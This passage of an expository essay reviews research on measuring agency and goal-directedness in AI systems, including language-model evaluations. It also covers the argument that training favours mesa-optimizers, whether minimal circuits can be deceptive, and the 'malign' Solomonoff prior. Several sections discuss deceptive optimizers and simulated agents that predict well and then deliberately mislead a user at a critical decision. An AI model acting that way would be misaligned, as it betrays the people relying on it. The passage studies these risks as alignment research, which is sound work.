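Kenton and colleagues don't need a list of goals, because they experiment on the system. In their example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right but slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse should choose right. Suppose the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left and give the mouse enough trials to notice. If the mouse switches to choosing left, it counts as an agent, because it has adapted to a change in what its actions achieve.

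Similar experiments can separate ends from means. The mouse normally also adapts if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way. Suppose the experimenters then give the mouse cheese regardless of where it ends up. If it stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

This test excludes things that succeed by accident. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it does not count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues argue that the rock could wrongly count as one under a definition based on compressing behaviour, because such a definition depends only on what the rock actually does.

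In the case of the heater rewired to cool, the thermostat passed this test only together with its designers. For the same reason, a trained policy that no longer learns is not usually an agent on its own, but it forms one together with its training process. The verdict therefore depends on the system's history. If one thermostat came from a factory and an identical one formed by chance, only the first would belong to a larger system that counts as an agent.

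The test also depends on how the observer draws the causal diagram. Kenton and colleagues separate ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from "mechanism" variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice or the mouse's decision rule. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* notes that an observer can draw essentially the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and that the algorithm finds an agent only when they are included. The distinction between the two kinds of variable is especially unclear for a language model with fixed weights. If its prompt explains that the heater now cools, the model may act differently. This counts as a change of policy if we treat the prompt as setting the policy, but not if we treat it as one more observation.

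Even the number of agents can depend on the diagram. Some learning systems have an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds two agents if the diagram includes the critic's predictions and one if it doesn't. Kenton and colleagues regard both diagrams as accurate, with different levels of detail.

### Relative or arbitrary

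Abel and colleagues generalise this point. They start from a definition under which a system has agency if it has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each property depends on a choice by the observer, and call the four choices together a reference frame.

They illustrate the boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, we can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and this choice may change its optimal policy. They also note that Kenton and colleagues' test for whether a system originates its actions gives answers only relative to a choice of causal variables, even though the answer seems clear for a bird flapping its wings and for a wall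 that a wrecking ball knocks over.

A made-up goal can fit any system, even a broken thermostat stuck on 20 degrees, so they argue that we need a further principle, such as usefulness for prediction, to decide which goals are meaningful. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. We can call a fixed policy adaptive because it gives different outputs for different inputs, or unchanging because it always gives the same output for the same input.

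Abel and colleagues offer these as philosophical arguments and leave a formal proof to future work. The arguments make a good case that agency is relative, but they do not show that it is arbitrary, although the paper calls the choice of frame arbitrary. A train's speed is also relative, but once we choose a frame, the speed is a matter of fact. In physics we can also convert speeds between frames, and some quantities are the same in every frame. Nobody has yet provided similar rules for agency, which seems a more serious problem than the relativity itself.

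The claims are also mostly that plausible frames can give different results. If a thermostat is an agent under one plausible frame but not another, it does not follow that the same is true of a person or a stone. A stone would be an agent only if a single frame gave it all four properties, and saying that it "wants to roll downhill" provides only the goal. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that predictive power could be one criterion. This would rule out many frames, but not all, since two frames can predict equally well.

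### Which goals the tests of language models assume

Recent tests of language models mostly assume a single goal, the one in the prompt. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue that goal:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of abilities} - \text{random performance}}$$

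A weak model can get a full score of 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. Everitt and colleagues first test how accurately the model can measure a block when that is its only task. They then simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well during the building task.

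Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, fell short of a full score on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and then moved on, even though it had noted that it should probably measure them several times. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked similarly across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about them.

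It is less clear that this stable property is a lack of goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, and that their test does not measure such goals. Suppose random towers average 15 cm and a model could reach 17 cm by taking 20 measurements, but it takes only 4 and reaches 16.5 cm. Its score is 0.75, which looks like a lack of effort. But if the goal also included a penalty of 0.1 cm per measurement, taking 4 measurements would be worth 16.1 cm and taking 20 only 15 cm, so the model would have pursued the goal better by taking fewer.

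*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also fixes the goal, which is to reach a marked square in a maze. The experimenters gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a full map and measured the share of its moves that were on a shortest path. That share fell from 97% on 7-by-7 grids to 79% on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just favoring one direction.

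The experimenters then added a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. The experimenters suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The wasted moves are errors if reaching the square is the only goal allowed, but many of them would count as pursuing a goal if the set of goals also included collecting keys. Similarly, the triangle that changed balloons counted as an agent once agents could switch goals.

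They also allowed for mistaken beliefs. They trained a small network to reconstruct the model's map of the maze from its activations, then checked each move against that reconstructed map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. This is weaker evidence of goal-pursuit than it seems, because in an open grid two of the four moves are often on a shortest path, so even an incorrect map would make many wrong moves look right by chance. Over all moves, 82.5% were correct on the reconstructed map, slightly fewer than the roughly 87% that were correct on the real one.

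The reconstructed map did better than the real one only when the experimenters considered several likely positions for the model and the goal instead of one. If a move counts as correct when it suits any of those positions, adding positions can't lower the score, just as adding utility functions can't lower the mouse's score.

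## The argument that training favours optimizers because they are short

All of these measures apply to a system that already exists. Whether training will produce a system that runs a search depends on the learner's prior. In the best-known argument for expecting search, Hubinger and colleagues claimed in 2019 that a search procedure is a short way to write down complicated behaviour and that training tends to find short solutions.

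### From varied tasks to search

The argument has three premises. Doing well on a varied task requires many different responses. A search procedure stores those responses compactly, because the model needs only a goal and a method for finding actions that serve it. Training favours compressed models. If these are true, then, other things being equal, training on varied tasks will tend to produce mesa-optimizers.

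Chess, Go and shogi are good examples of the premise about variety, since a tree search guided by rules of thumb plays well from any position. Tic-tac-toe is small enough that a few simple rules are enough to play it well. When a classifier has to learn random labels, there is no pattern in them for it to compress.

To show how search saves space, Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that must output a path through a maze it is given. The list of turns through one long maze is long, while a general path-finding program is fairly short. Training that strongly favoured short programs could therefore produce a model that solves every maze, even if it was trained on only one.

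But a short program can solve a task without searching. Alex Altair points out in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) that keeping to the left wall solves every maze without loops. That rule is probably shorter than any program that searches for a path, and it does not represent an objective. The compression argument works only if search is shorter than every rule of thumb that performs as well, but Hubinger and colleagues compare search mainly with memorisation.

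Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to think that training favours compressed models. Designers may penalise large weights or make parts of a network share weights. Limits on a network's size favour models that get more performance out of the available space. Networks also seem to fit simple functions without any explicit penalty, although which functions count as simple for them is an empirical question. Hubinger and colleagues find it plausible that the shortest source code for a task would be an optimizer, but they are less sure about realistic training methods.

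A companion argument in the same paper does without description length. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training supplies $P$ bits in total, and the environment has $N$ versions that each need a completely different policy. Training can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a model that does $x$ bits of search in whichever version it meets. The other $P - f(x)$ bits go into tuning, spread over all $N$ versions, so each version gets

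$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose it takes 50 bits of training to add one bit of search ability, which helps on every version of a task. With 10 versions, spending those 50 bits on tuning instead would add 5 bits to each, so tuning is better. With 1,000 versions, tuning would add only 0.05 bits to each, so search is better. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most questionable is probably that no two versions share a policy, because that excludes anything like the left-wall rule.

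The paper also lists factors that work against search, above all penalties on running time. A model that searches does work at run time that could have been done during training, so a time penalty favours models that have already learned rules of thumb. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect penalties on length to favour mesa-optimizers and penalties on time to disfavour them. Gradient descent is another obstacle, because it changes a network in small steps that improve performance, and a search algorithm may bring no benefit until much of it is in place. A network that cannot store intermediate results has less time to search, and a network has less need to learn search if it has a built-in tree search or its task is narrow. On the other hand, a model that predicts people may have to represent how they pursue goals, and it could reuse that representation to pursue a goal itself.

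In 2019, developers used far more computation to train most models than to run them, and Hubinger and colleagues thought this favoured tuned rules of thumb. The balance has since shifted, because many language models now write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

### One policy in three languages

How much shorter a search makes a model depends on how one writes the model down. Take a family of puzzles like sliding-tile puzzles. Every position allows four moves, a short rule gives the result of each move, and the player has to reach one fixed target position. Assume no simple rule of thumb finds the best move.

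The most basic language allows only tables. It takes two bits to specify one of four moves, so a table of best moves is 200 bits long for 100 positions and 2 million bits long for a million.

Suppose that a planner and the rules of the puzzle together take 1,500 bits in a programming language. The program also needs the number of positions and the target, which take about 7 bits each for 100 positions and 20 bits each for a million, so the total rises only from 1,514 bits to 1,540. The table is shorter than the planning program up to about 760 positions, and longer beyond that.

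This crossing point depends on the language. Each extra bit in the planner raises it by half a position. If the language has a built-in planner and the 1,500 bits shrink to 20, the program becomes shorter than the table at about 14 positions. If translation into another language adds 5,200 bits, as much as Tromp's interpreter takes in C, the crossing point rises to about 3,400. But every general-purpose language has a crossing point, because the table grows with the number of positions while the planner stays the same length.

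The saving also depends on having a short rule for what each move does. In a maze with exactly one route between any two squares, arrows pointing from each square towards the exit run along every passage, so the maze and the arrows can each be worked out from the other. A program that stores the maze and plans a route is therefore no shorter than one that stores the arrows. Hubinger and colleagues' maze example avoids this problem because the model receives the maze as an input.

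The third language is a loop-free circuit, a network of logic gates that signals pass through once. A program can run the same instructions a million times, but a circuit needs separate gates for each repetition. Suppose ten moves are always enough to solve the puzzle. A circuit that tries every plan needs separate gates for each of the $4^{10}$ plans, about a million. Dynamic programming needs fewer gates for small puzzles. It works out the best move from every position when one move is left, uses those results to do the same for two moves left, and so on up to ten. With 100 positions and four possible moves from each, that takes 4,000 updates.

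| Description | 100 positions | 1 million positions |
|---|---|---|
| Table of best moves | 200 bits | 2 million bits |
| Planning program | 1,514 bits | 1,540 bits |
| Circuit that tries every ten-move plan | 1 million plans | 1 million plans |
| Circuit that uses dynamic programming | 4,000 updates | 40 million updates |

A circuit can also contain the table, using very roughly one gate per bit. Every update and every plan takes at least one gate and usually many more, so the table is the smallest circuit for 100 positions and almost certainly for a million. The table is smaller than a dynamic programming circuit for any number of positions, because dynamic programming needs 40 updates per position and the table needs 2 bits. With a fixed target, the updates give the same results every time, so a designer can do them once in advance and keep only the answers, which are the table.

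If the target instead varies and comes as part of the input, the table needs an entry for every pair of position and target, which takes 20,000 bits for 100 positions and 2 trillion bits for a million. The dynamic programming circuit stays about the same size. If each update takes five gates, this circuit becomes smaller than the table at about 100 targets, regardless of the number of positions. Having many positions is therefore not enough to make a search circuit smaller than a table; the target also has to vary.

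### Network weights as a language

Trained networks do not use any of these three languages. On AXRP, Filan asked Hubinger in which languages optimizers are simple, mentioning a network's number of layers and its L2 norm, a measure of the overall size of its weights. Hubinger did not know, but guessed that a bare-bones search would not be very hard to write in network weights, that having many layers would help, and that selecting for shallow networks would therefore work against search.

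A plain feed-forward network is close to the loop-free circuit. Each weight acts once on the way from input to output, so every round of a search needs its own weights, and training has to find the same step again in each place. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* argues that looping optimization algorithms should be hard for gradient descent to discover. Its author had briefly given up the claim because of a paper that found a variant of gradient descent inside a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. But that transformer was a simplified, single-layer model trained on very particular problems.

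*Why mesa optimization is less likely under gradient descent* offers a counterargument that gradient descent changes many weights at once, so each part of a complicated algorithm does not have to be useful alone, whereas in evolution it does. This seems to help only a little, because gradient descent calculates the effect of changing each weight with the rest of the network as it is, and so does little to develop a part that depends on other parts that do not exist yet. Recurrent networks and language models that write out their reasoning reuse the same weights at every step, which makes them more like programs than circuits.

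*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) rejects the premise that training rewards short descriptions. Human programmers usually want the shortest program that solves a problem, because their time is worth more than the computer's, and that program is often a search. Training a network, however, fills in the details of a computation whose size is already fixed. The post's example is a network that runs 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications and additions each, or 5 billion operations in total. If it scored a million ten-move plans, it could spend at most 5,000 operations on each, even if it did nothing else. A search in such a network uses operations that could have run a better rule of thumb, and training gives little or no reward for the shorter description. The post makes an exception for tasks with few shortcuts, such as randomly generated mazes.

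This objection is strongest against models that list many candidates and score them. In the comments, the alignment researcher John Wentworth defends a broader meaning of "search": any general method that takes a problem from a wide class and returns a good plan. People, for instance, rarely try thousands of options and spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies. Such a method might well fit a fixed budget if the goals vary enough, as dynamic programming did in the puzzle with many targets.

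Even if training favours simple functions, those functions may not have short descriptions. In *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), Hubinger, posting as evhub, suggested that larger networks can find simpler functions than smaller ones, which would keep the compression argument relevant as networks grow. John Maxwell objected in the comments that people use "simple" both for smooth functions and for functions with short descriptions. A tall square wave has a short description but isn't smooth, and a penalty on large weights makes a function smoother without shortening its description. Smooth functions may tend to be compressible, but Maxwell argued that evidence of one kind of simplicity isn't evidence of another just because both are called simplicity.

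### Whether a time penalty excludes deceptive optimizers

If search takes time, heavily penalising computation time might exclude dangerous optimizers. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered this in his 2018 post *Open question*, which asks whether the smallest loop-free circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon". A daemon is an agent that predicts well because it has realised that only good predictors survive, and that may use its predictions to pursue its own goals once conditions change.

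Christiano was fairly convinced that daemons are a problem for Solomonoff induction because it has too much computing power, but he suspected that the fastest solution to a problem never contains a daemon. A daemon has to work out whether predicting well serves its goals. As long as it does serve them, a circuit can skip that reasoning and just predict, which takes fewer gates.

This argument is hard to turn into a proof, partly because nobody has a precise definition of a daemon. A daemon's reasoning about its goals could also be so tangled with the useful calculation that no efficient method could separate them, especially if cryptography hides how the circuit works. A proof only has to show that a smaller circuit exists, but the natural way to show this is to explain how to build one. Christiano did not think the question very important in itself, because almost all realistic training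 involves a strong preference for simplicity, for example through shared weights.

Hubinger and colleagues make a stronger conjecture, which they label speculative, that neither the circuit with the fewest gates nor the one with the fewest layers can be a mesa-optimizer of any kind. The puzzle with many targets casts some doubt on the claim about gates, since the smallest circuit that solves it may well calculate which moves lead to the target. It does not refute the claim, because a circuit that works in some other way might be smaller.

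*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) argues against Christiano's narrower hope, on two assumptions. The first is that there is a set of natural tasks, such as "classify this image, given these labelled examples", for which the smallest circuit that scores at least $B$ on average learns a policy from the examples and then runs it. The second is that for at least one of these tasks, $T_{\text{bad}}$, the learned policy is deceptive. This could happen because the search that takes the least computation may not find the policy that takes the least computation to run. For example, the circuit might look for policies with short descriptions, and a short policy might be a deceptive optimizer.

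Hubinger then combines the $n$ tasks in the set into one large task, $T^*$. It starts by picking one of them at random, with equal chances, and carries on exactly as that task would. The expected score of a policy $\pi$ on the large task is

$$V_{T^*}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_{T_i}(\pi)$$

which is its average score on the original set. A circuit therefore reaches $B$ on $T^*$ exactly when it reaches $B$ on the set, and the smallest circuit that does so is the same in both cases. Since $T^*$ sometimes turns out to be $T_{\text{bad}}$, its smallest circuit is sometimes deceptive.

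One commenter noticed that this proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive". It would work for any other property, such as a tendency to misclassify cats, and it doesn't require the circuit to learn anything. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks misbehaves on one of them, then the smallest circuit for some single task misbehaves. The converse is trivial, because a set can contain just one task. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general. The whole argument therefore depends on its assumptions, which he said the story about learning is there to make plausible.

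Another commenter doubted that the smallest circuit would learn. People use machine learning because they cannot write a good image classifier directly, but the smallest circuit need not be one that anybody could find. It could identify its task and use a built-in policy for it. Hubinger replied that built-in policies take more space with every task added, whereas a learning algorithm does not grow, so with enough tasks learning takes less space. One example is finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function, where gradient descent seems hard to improve on. The commenter accepted that a lookup table would fail there but expected good rules of thumb to be more efficient than learning.

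The sliding puzzle supports Hubinger's point about tables, since search needed fewer gates than a table once there were enough targets. It does not address the point about rules of thumb, because the puzzle is assumed to have none.

The two also discussed whether the smallest circuit is the fastest program. If a computer simulates one gate at a time, running time depends on the number of gates. If gates work in parallel, it depends on the number of layers, and looking up a move in a huge table takes little time. Two-way switches can pick one of a million stored moves in 20 stages and one of a trillion in 40. Hubinger's claim that the penalty on tables eventually becomes too large is convincing if the penalty is on gates, but not if it is on layers alone.

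Hubinger concludes that penalising time cannot fully protect against deceptive models, though it may still be part of a full protection. Fixing this would require making the circuit's own search favour small circuits too, a problem Hubinger calls "forwarding the guarantee".

Excluding search might not exclude dangerous behaviour. Filan pointed out on AXRP that a lookup table could store everything a dangerous optimizer would do. Hubinger thought training was very unlikely to find such a table, because the table would also have to contain the optimizer's responses to situations that never arose in training.

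### Whether good behaviour implies an agent inside

A more general form of the compression argument, which leaves out the training process, is the idea that any system that behaves well enough and has a short enough description must have the structure of an agent. *Agent structure problem* calls this a "pre-formal conjecture" and traces its recent history to a short 2019 post in which Scott Garrabrant, one of Hubinger's co-authors, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. A giant look-up table, the obvious candidate for a counterexample, may not be one, because Garrabrant also counts agent-like architecture in a system's history. Perhaps only an agent could have produced the right table.

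Altair tries to exclude tables by their length. We run every policy from a large class in every environment from another large class, then discard the policies that perform too far below the ideal and those whose descriptions are longer than some limit. A table needs a row for each possible sequence of observations, so with only two possible observations per step, it needs about a billion rows for the thirtieth step alone.

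Altair's working definition of an agent has three parts: a model of the world, a planning module and a representation of values. Altair hopes to find a formula for the least amount of agent structure that a surviving policy can have, given the length limit, the running time and the shortfall in performance. That amount should rise as the runs get longer, the shortfall gets smaller and the length limit gets tighter. The limit must stay above the length of the shortest agent, or it would exclude agents too. Altair does not yet have a theorem or even a precise conjecture, because the amount of agent structure is still undefined. Altair writes that a disproof would be just as interesting.

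Changing the reference machine matters much less for tables than for rules of thumb. A table grows exponentially with the length of the run, while the constant for translating between machines stays fixed, so a length limit can exclude tables on every machine if runs are long enough. But if a successful rule of thumb is only 100 bits longer than the shortest agent on one machine, it could be shorter than the agent on another. On that second machine, no length limit would exclude the rule and keep the agent.

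A policy can also plan without having separable parts. Alex Flint gives an example in a comment on Wentworth's 2022 post *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*. Flint's agent repeatedly samples a possible model of the world and adjusts its plan a little in response. It never stores a best model. In the long run it should arrive at the same plan as an agent with a separate model and planner, but it generally needs more computation to do so. A length limit seems unlikely to exclude this agent. Flint suggests that a theorem about the most computationally efficient agents would be more interesting.

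Another of Flint's examples shows how efficiency could produce a separate world model and planner. A computer builds robots to collect some resource, and every day it makes more robots like those that did best the day before. This works slowly, with no obvious world model or planner. Engineers could speed it up by training a model to predict how well each robot policy will do, then searching for policies with high predictions. The system would then have both a model and a planner because they save time. In the compression argument, search makes a program shorter but slower. Both can be true because the predictor saves days of trials with real robots, while searching with it still takes more computation than looking up a stored answer.

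Altair also suggests requiring robustness instead of limiting length. If we add new environments, a table has no rows for the new observations, while an agent may cope with them. The result would then depend on which environments we add instead of which programming language we use. For example, the left-wall rule would meet this requirement until somebody added a maze with loops.

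## Whether the simplest predictors contain agents

Altair's conjecture is about policies that act. A program that only predicts the next bit of a sequence may also contain an agent, though this seems less likely because the program has no goal to pursue. In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Christiano argued that when somebody uses the Solomonoff prior for an important decision, some of the programs it weights most heavily may simulate universes with intelligent inhabitants. These inhabitants would choose their program's output to influence whoever is using the prior. Christiano and others call a prior with this problem "malign".

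### How a simulated civilisation could change a prediction

Suppose we use the prior to predict what somebody will type next. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) lists several programs that could do this. One simulates the typist and the room, another simulates the Earth, and a third simulates our universe from the beginning and picks out the typist. The third may be shorter than the second, because the universe probably had a simpler beginning than the Earth and the Solomonoff prior doesn't depend on running time. A fourth program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and pass on what the typist types. If that universe is much simpler than ours, the fourth program could be the shortest.

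Mark Xu compares this to a version of Python in which every letter of code has to appear ten times in a row. Text inside quotation marks is exempt, and the "exec" command runs such text as code. The shortest way to write almost any long program is therefore to write it in ordinary Python inside quotation marks. If the modified language had safety features that ordinary Python lacks, these programs would bypass them.

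To influence us, the inhabitants must first discover that their own physics is simple, so programs simulating them have a lot of weight. They then look for an output channel, a part of their universe that such a program might read. For example, a program could simulate our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, output 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. Whoever controlled the iron would control the output, though a real attempt would use a channel that takes fewer bits to describe. Finally, the inhabitants work out who is using a simplicity prior for an important decision and output the data that this user will see. Their program keeps its weight as long as the data match, and at the moment of the decision they output something false.

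One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then switches to wrong predictions must be longer than one that always predicts correctly. Mark Xu replies that the program doesn't need code for the switch. It contains only the laws of a universe, a starting state and a rule for reading the output, and the plan to deceive arises when the program runs.

### Counting the bits

Mark Xu uses the Game of Life as an example of a simple universe. Programmers who compete to write short code have produced versions in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, in different languages. Xu takes the shortest, then adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 bytes for the output channel. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate. Some patterns of only 10 live cells grow forever, but growing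 forever is much simpler than producing intelligent life.

Mark Xu sets these 16 bytes against the data that the user has already fed into the prior, which would contain at least a million bytes of information. This makes the agents look very cheap. But the ordinary program, which simulates our universe and reads the user's sensor, has to reproduce the same data, so the more useful comparison is between the two programs. The agents' program has more weight if

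$$u + c + w + t < p + s$$

It takes $u$ bits to specify the agents' universe and $c$ bits to specify their output channel. Their willingness to interfere adds $w$ bits, so if one civilisation in 128 tries, $w$ is 7. Picking out the user they target takes another $t$ bits. On the other side, it takes $p$ bits to specify our physics and the starting state of our universe, and $s$ bits to specify where the sensor is and how to read it.

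The argument depends on $s$ being large. The laws of physics don't distinguish a camera on Earth from the inside of a star, so the ordinary program needs bits to locate the camera. The agents only consider places where somebody is making decisions. If one place in a quadrillion qualifies, ignoring the others saves them 50 bits. They can also concentrate on users whose reference machine gives the agents' universe a short description. Mark Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion users have such a machine, which saves another 20 to 30 bits, and that one decision in a thousand is important, which saves 10 more. Participants in the debate call this kind of saving the "anthropic update".

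Christiano discussed the costs in more detail with the researcher Michael Cohen, in the comments on Cohen's *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021). Cohen pointed out that a program could make the same savings without any agents, by searching directly for data that important decisions depend on. Both programs would then have to pick out our camera from the same short list, so that cost cancels. Cohen gave a best guess for each remaining step, and a range with an even chance of containing the figure that Cohen would settle on after an hour's more thought:

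| Step | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has not yet started its output | 18 | 10–30 |
| The agents guess correctly how to control the output | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate data that matter to users | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to betray the user later | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total with agents | 96 | |
| Direct search for important data | 30 | 18–100 |

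On these guesses, the direct search is 66 bits shorter, which gives it about $7 \times 10^{19}$ times the weight. Cohen later lowered the 40 bits to 25, which still leaves a gap of 51 bits.

Christiano thought the bits for the first three steps should not be counted separately, because a program could instead scan many universes for a signal that civilisations build in order to be found. Such a signal should be easier to describe than "data that an important decision depends on". The program would also largely skip the fourth step, because it finds civilisations that have already decided to interfere. If their willingness accounts for 7 bits, the rest of the program must take fewer than 23 bits for it to be shorter than Cohen's direct search. Nobody has written either program, and Cohen's range for the direct search alone is wider than the disputed gap, so the estimates do not show which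 is shorter.

### Changing the machine

A gap of 66 bits is also small compared with Tromp's 232-bit interpreter. Mark Xu's four versions of the Game of Life differ in length by up to 90 bytes, or 720 bits, so choosing the longest instead of the shortest divides the agents' weight by $2^{720}$.

Even though the two programs are very long, a relatively small change in length can greatly change the odds between them, because the odds depend on the difference between their lengths. Suppose each program takes about 8 million bits. Tromp's Brainfuck interpreter is 829 bits long, which is only 0.01% of that. But if one program grows by 829 bits and the other stays the same, the odds change by a factor of $2^{829}$.

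Any part that the two programs share does cancel on every machine. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Cole Wyeth, 2025) quotes Wei Dai's version of the argument, in which the user's universe and the simulators' universe have the same laws of physics but different starting states. The comparison then depends only on those starting states and on two pointers, one to the real user and one to a simulated copy. Dai imagines a trillion simulated copies. Picking out one of them takes about 40 bits, which cancels the advantage of having so many, so the simulators don't get a trillion times the weight they would have with one easily found copy.

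Agents can emerge without knowing anything about the reference machine, but they need some knowledge of it to choose a channel and a target. Cohen doubted that they could get this knowledge. A Turing machine with ten states, two working tapes and one input tape can be in 80 different situations, and in each it can write a 0, a 1 or nothing to its output. The agents live on the working tapes and never see the output, so they cannot tell which of the $3^{80}$ possible output rules applies, which leaves them with about 127 bits of uncertainty.

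Christiano replied that none of those rules reads a camera on Earth either. An ordinary program also needs extra code to find and decode the camera's data, so the agents' signal only has to be easier to read than that data. The agents could use many channels at once, for example by arranging star-sized clumps of matter, controlling the highest-energy events in their universe or building a quadrillion cameras. Cohen accepted that writing a 1,000-bit string somewhere would make the string more likely to appear in the output, but thought the agents' control would remain slight. Christiano seems right to compare the agents' signal with the camera's data, although which is easier to read again depends on the machine.

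An odd machine can help the agents if it has a one-bit instruction for their universe, because $u$ then almost disappears. Agents who knew this would have a reason to target the machine's users. A machine can also defeat the agents if it has our physics and the address of our camera built in, which makes $p + s$ almost disappear instead. The information vantage point of Ebtekar and colleagues would also remove most of $p + s$ for an observer who could already look up the physics and the address, but no actual observer can.

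Mark Xu also considers choosing the machine by a very precise historical detail, so that agents would have to simulate our history exactly to learn which machine we use. This could remove the 20 to 30 bits they save by targeting favourable machines. It would not remove universes that happen to have short descriptions on the machine we end up with. It would also fail if simulating our history exactly took little computation, or if civilisations in different universes could coordinate so that each covered some of the machines.

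### Limits on the agents' influence

On a computable sequence, the agents cannot mislead a Solomonoff predictor indefinitely, because of the error bound that Leike and Hutter cite. Each false output that the user can check also rules out the program that produced it. But the bound counts every error equally, however much harm it does. If a government surrendered its army because of one false prediction, a thousand correct predictions afterwards would not help.

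Commenters on Wyeth's post disagreed about how much the bound helps. One defended a computable version of the predictor, which considers only programs below a fixed length and running time and has a similar bound. Another replied that agents could predict well for as long as they liked and save their errors for when it mattered, and wanted a post explaining how the bound excludes such agents. The second commenter seems right that a limit on total error cannot exclude one well-timed error.

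Wyeth thinks the danger should fade, because the moments worth interfering with have short descriptions and few descriptions are short. Only 1,023 strings have fewer than 10 bits. A user who has passed many such moments without interference has evidence against the simulators. But Wyeth expects the danger to fade slowly enough that the possibility of interference could affect the user for many years.

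The agents' limited knowledge of the user is a more serious problem for the argument. *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (nostalgebraist, 2024) points out that the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so a civilisation in a computable universe cannot run it or simulate anyone who does. The users it can simulate must rely on approximations, and practical approximations would favour fast programs, which excludes slow simulations of universes. The civilisation can therefore influence only the exact prior, and it cannot work out how people will use that.

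One commenter answered that rough knowledge is enough. If ten experts advise a government, one of them can guess what will make officials trust some experts more than others, without building a copy of the government. nostalgebraist replied that a small error in an approximation can sometimes change a system's whole behaviour. For example, a model of air flow that leaves out the thin layer of air next to an aircraft's wing gives badly wrong values for the forces on the wing. The expert example shows that influence is possible without exact simulation, but vague knowledge still increases $t$, by 20 bits if the agents have to spread their guesses over a million equally likely users.

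### Whether a speed prior helps

Simulating a universe takes a very long time, which a speed prior penalizes. Mark Xu thinks such a prior might reduce the agents' weight, because they have to evolve, take control of their universe, work out its physics and simulate other universes before they can predict anything. But a universe with very fast agents could still have the most weight.

The effect of a speed prior depends on what the agents compete with. Suppose the ordinary program simulates our whole universe in $10^{120}$ steps, and the agents' program takes a million times as many. In Filan and colleagues' version, running time adds 399 bits to the first and 419 to the second. The agents' extra work adds only 20 bits, which the anthropic update could easily offset. Now suppose a third program predicts the same data in $10^{15}$ steps by using shortcuts, as a weather model does. Its running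 time adds only 50 bits, so it beats the ordinary program unless its code is more than about 350 bits longer. For the agents' program, the threshold is about 370 bits. A speed prior helps if there are shortcuts like this that don't take too many bits to write down.

The fast program might have goals of its own. According to another comment under Wyeth's post, a time limit will usually exclude a full simulation of our universe too, so the predictor could end up using some efficient learning algorithm instead. As in Hubinger's argument about minimal circuits, penalizing the outer program's running time does not determine what that algorithm finds.

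In a review of Mark Xu's essay, Kosoy thinks the problem could also affect speed priors and neural networks. An intelligent predictor could reason in general terms about which civilisations are common, what they want and whether they would simulate a machine in its position. This takes much less computation than simulating their universe in detail, so a time penalty would be much less effective against such a predictor. However, a short program that predicts the next bit may not be capable of this reasoning.

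### Versions without the Solomonoff prior

Kosoy traces the problem to "cartesian" hypotheses, which describe the predictor's own observations directly instead of a world that happens to contain the predictor. Such a hypothesis has to explain why the data come from this particular sensor, and "somebody is simulating this sensor" is a short explanation. Wyeth similarly argues that Solomonoff induction does not assume it runs on a computer, so it assigns a low probability to receiving data from a robot rather than, say, a dust cloud. For people, who know that any predictor has to run somewhere, the same observation is only weak evidence of simulators. Wyeth now accepts that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice. For it to be malign, the simulators' universe would have to be simple, produce life fairly early, have enormous computing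 power and contain agents who care about influencing other universes.

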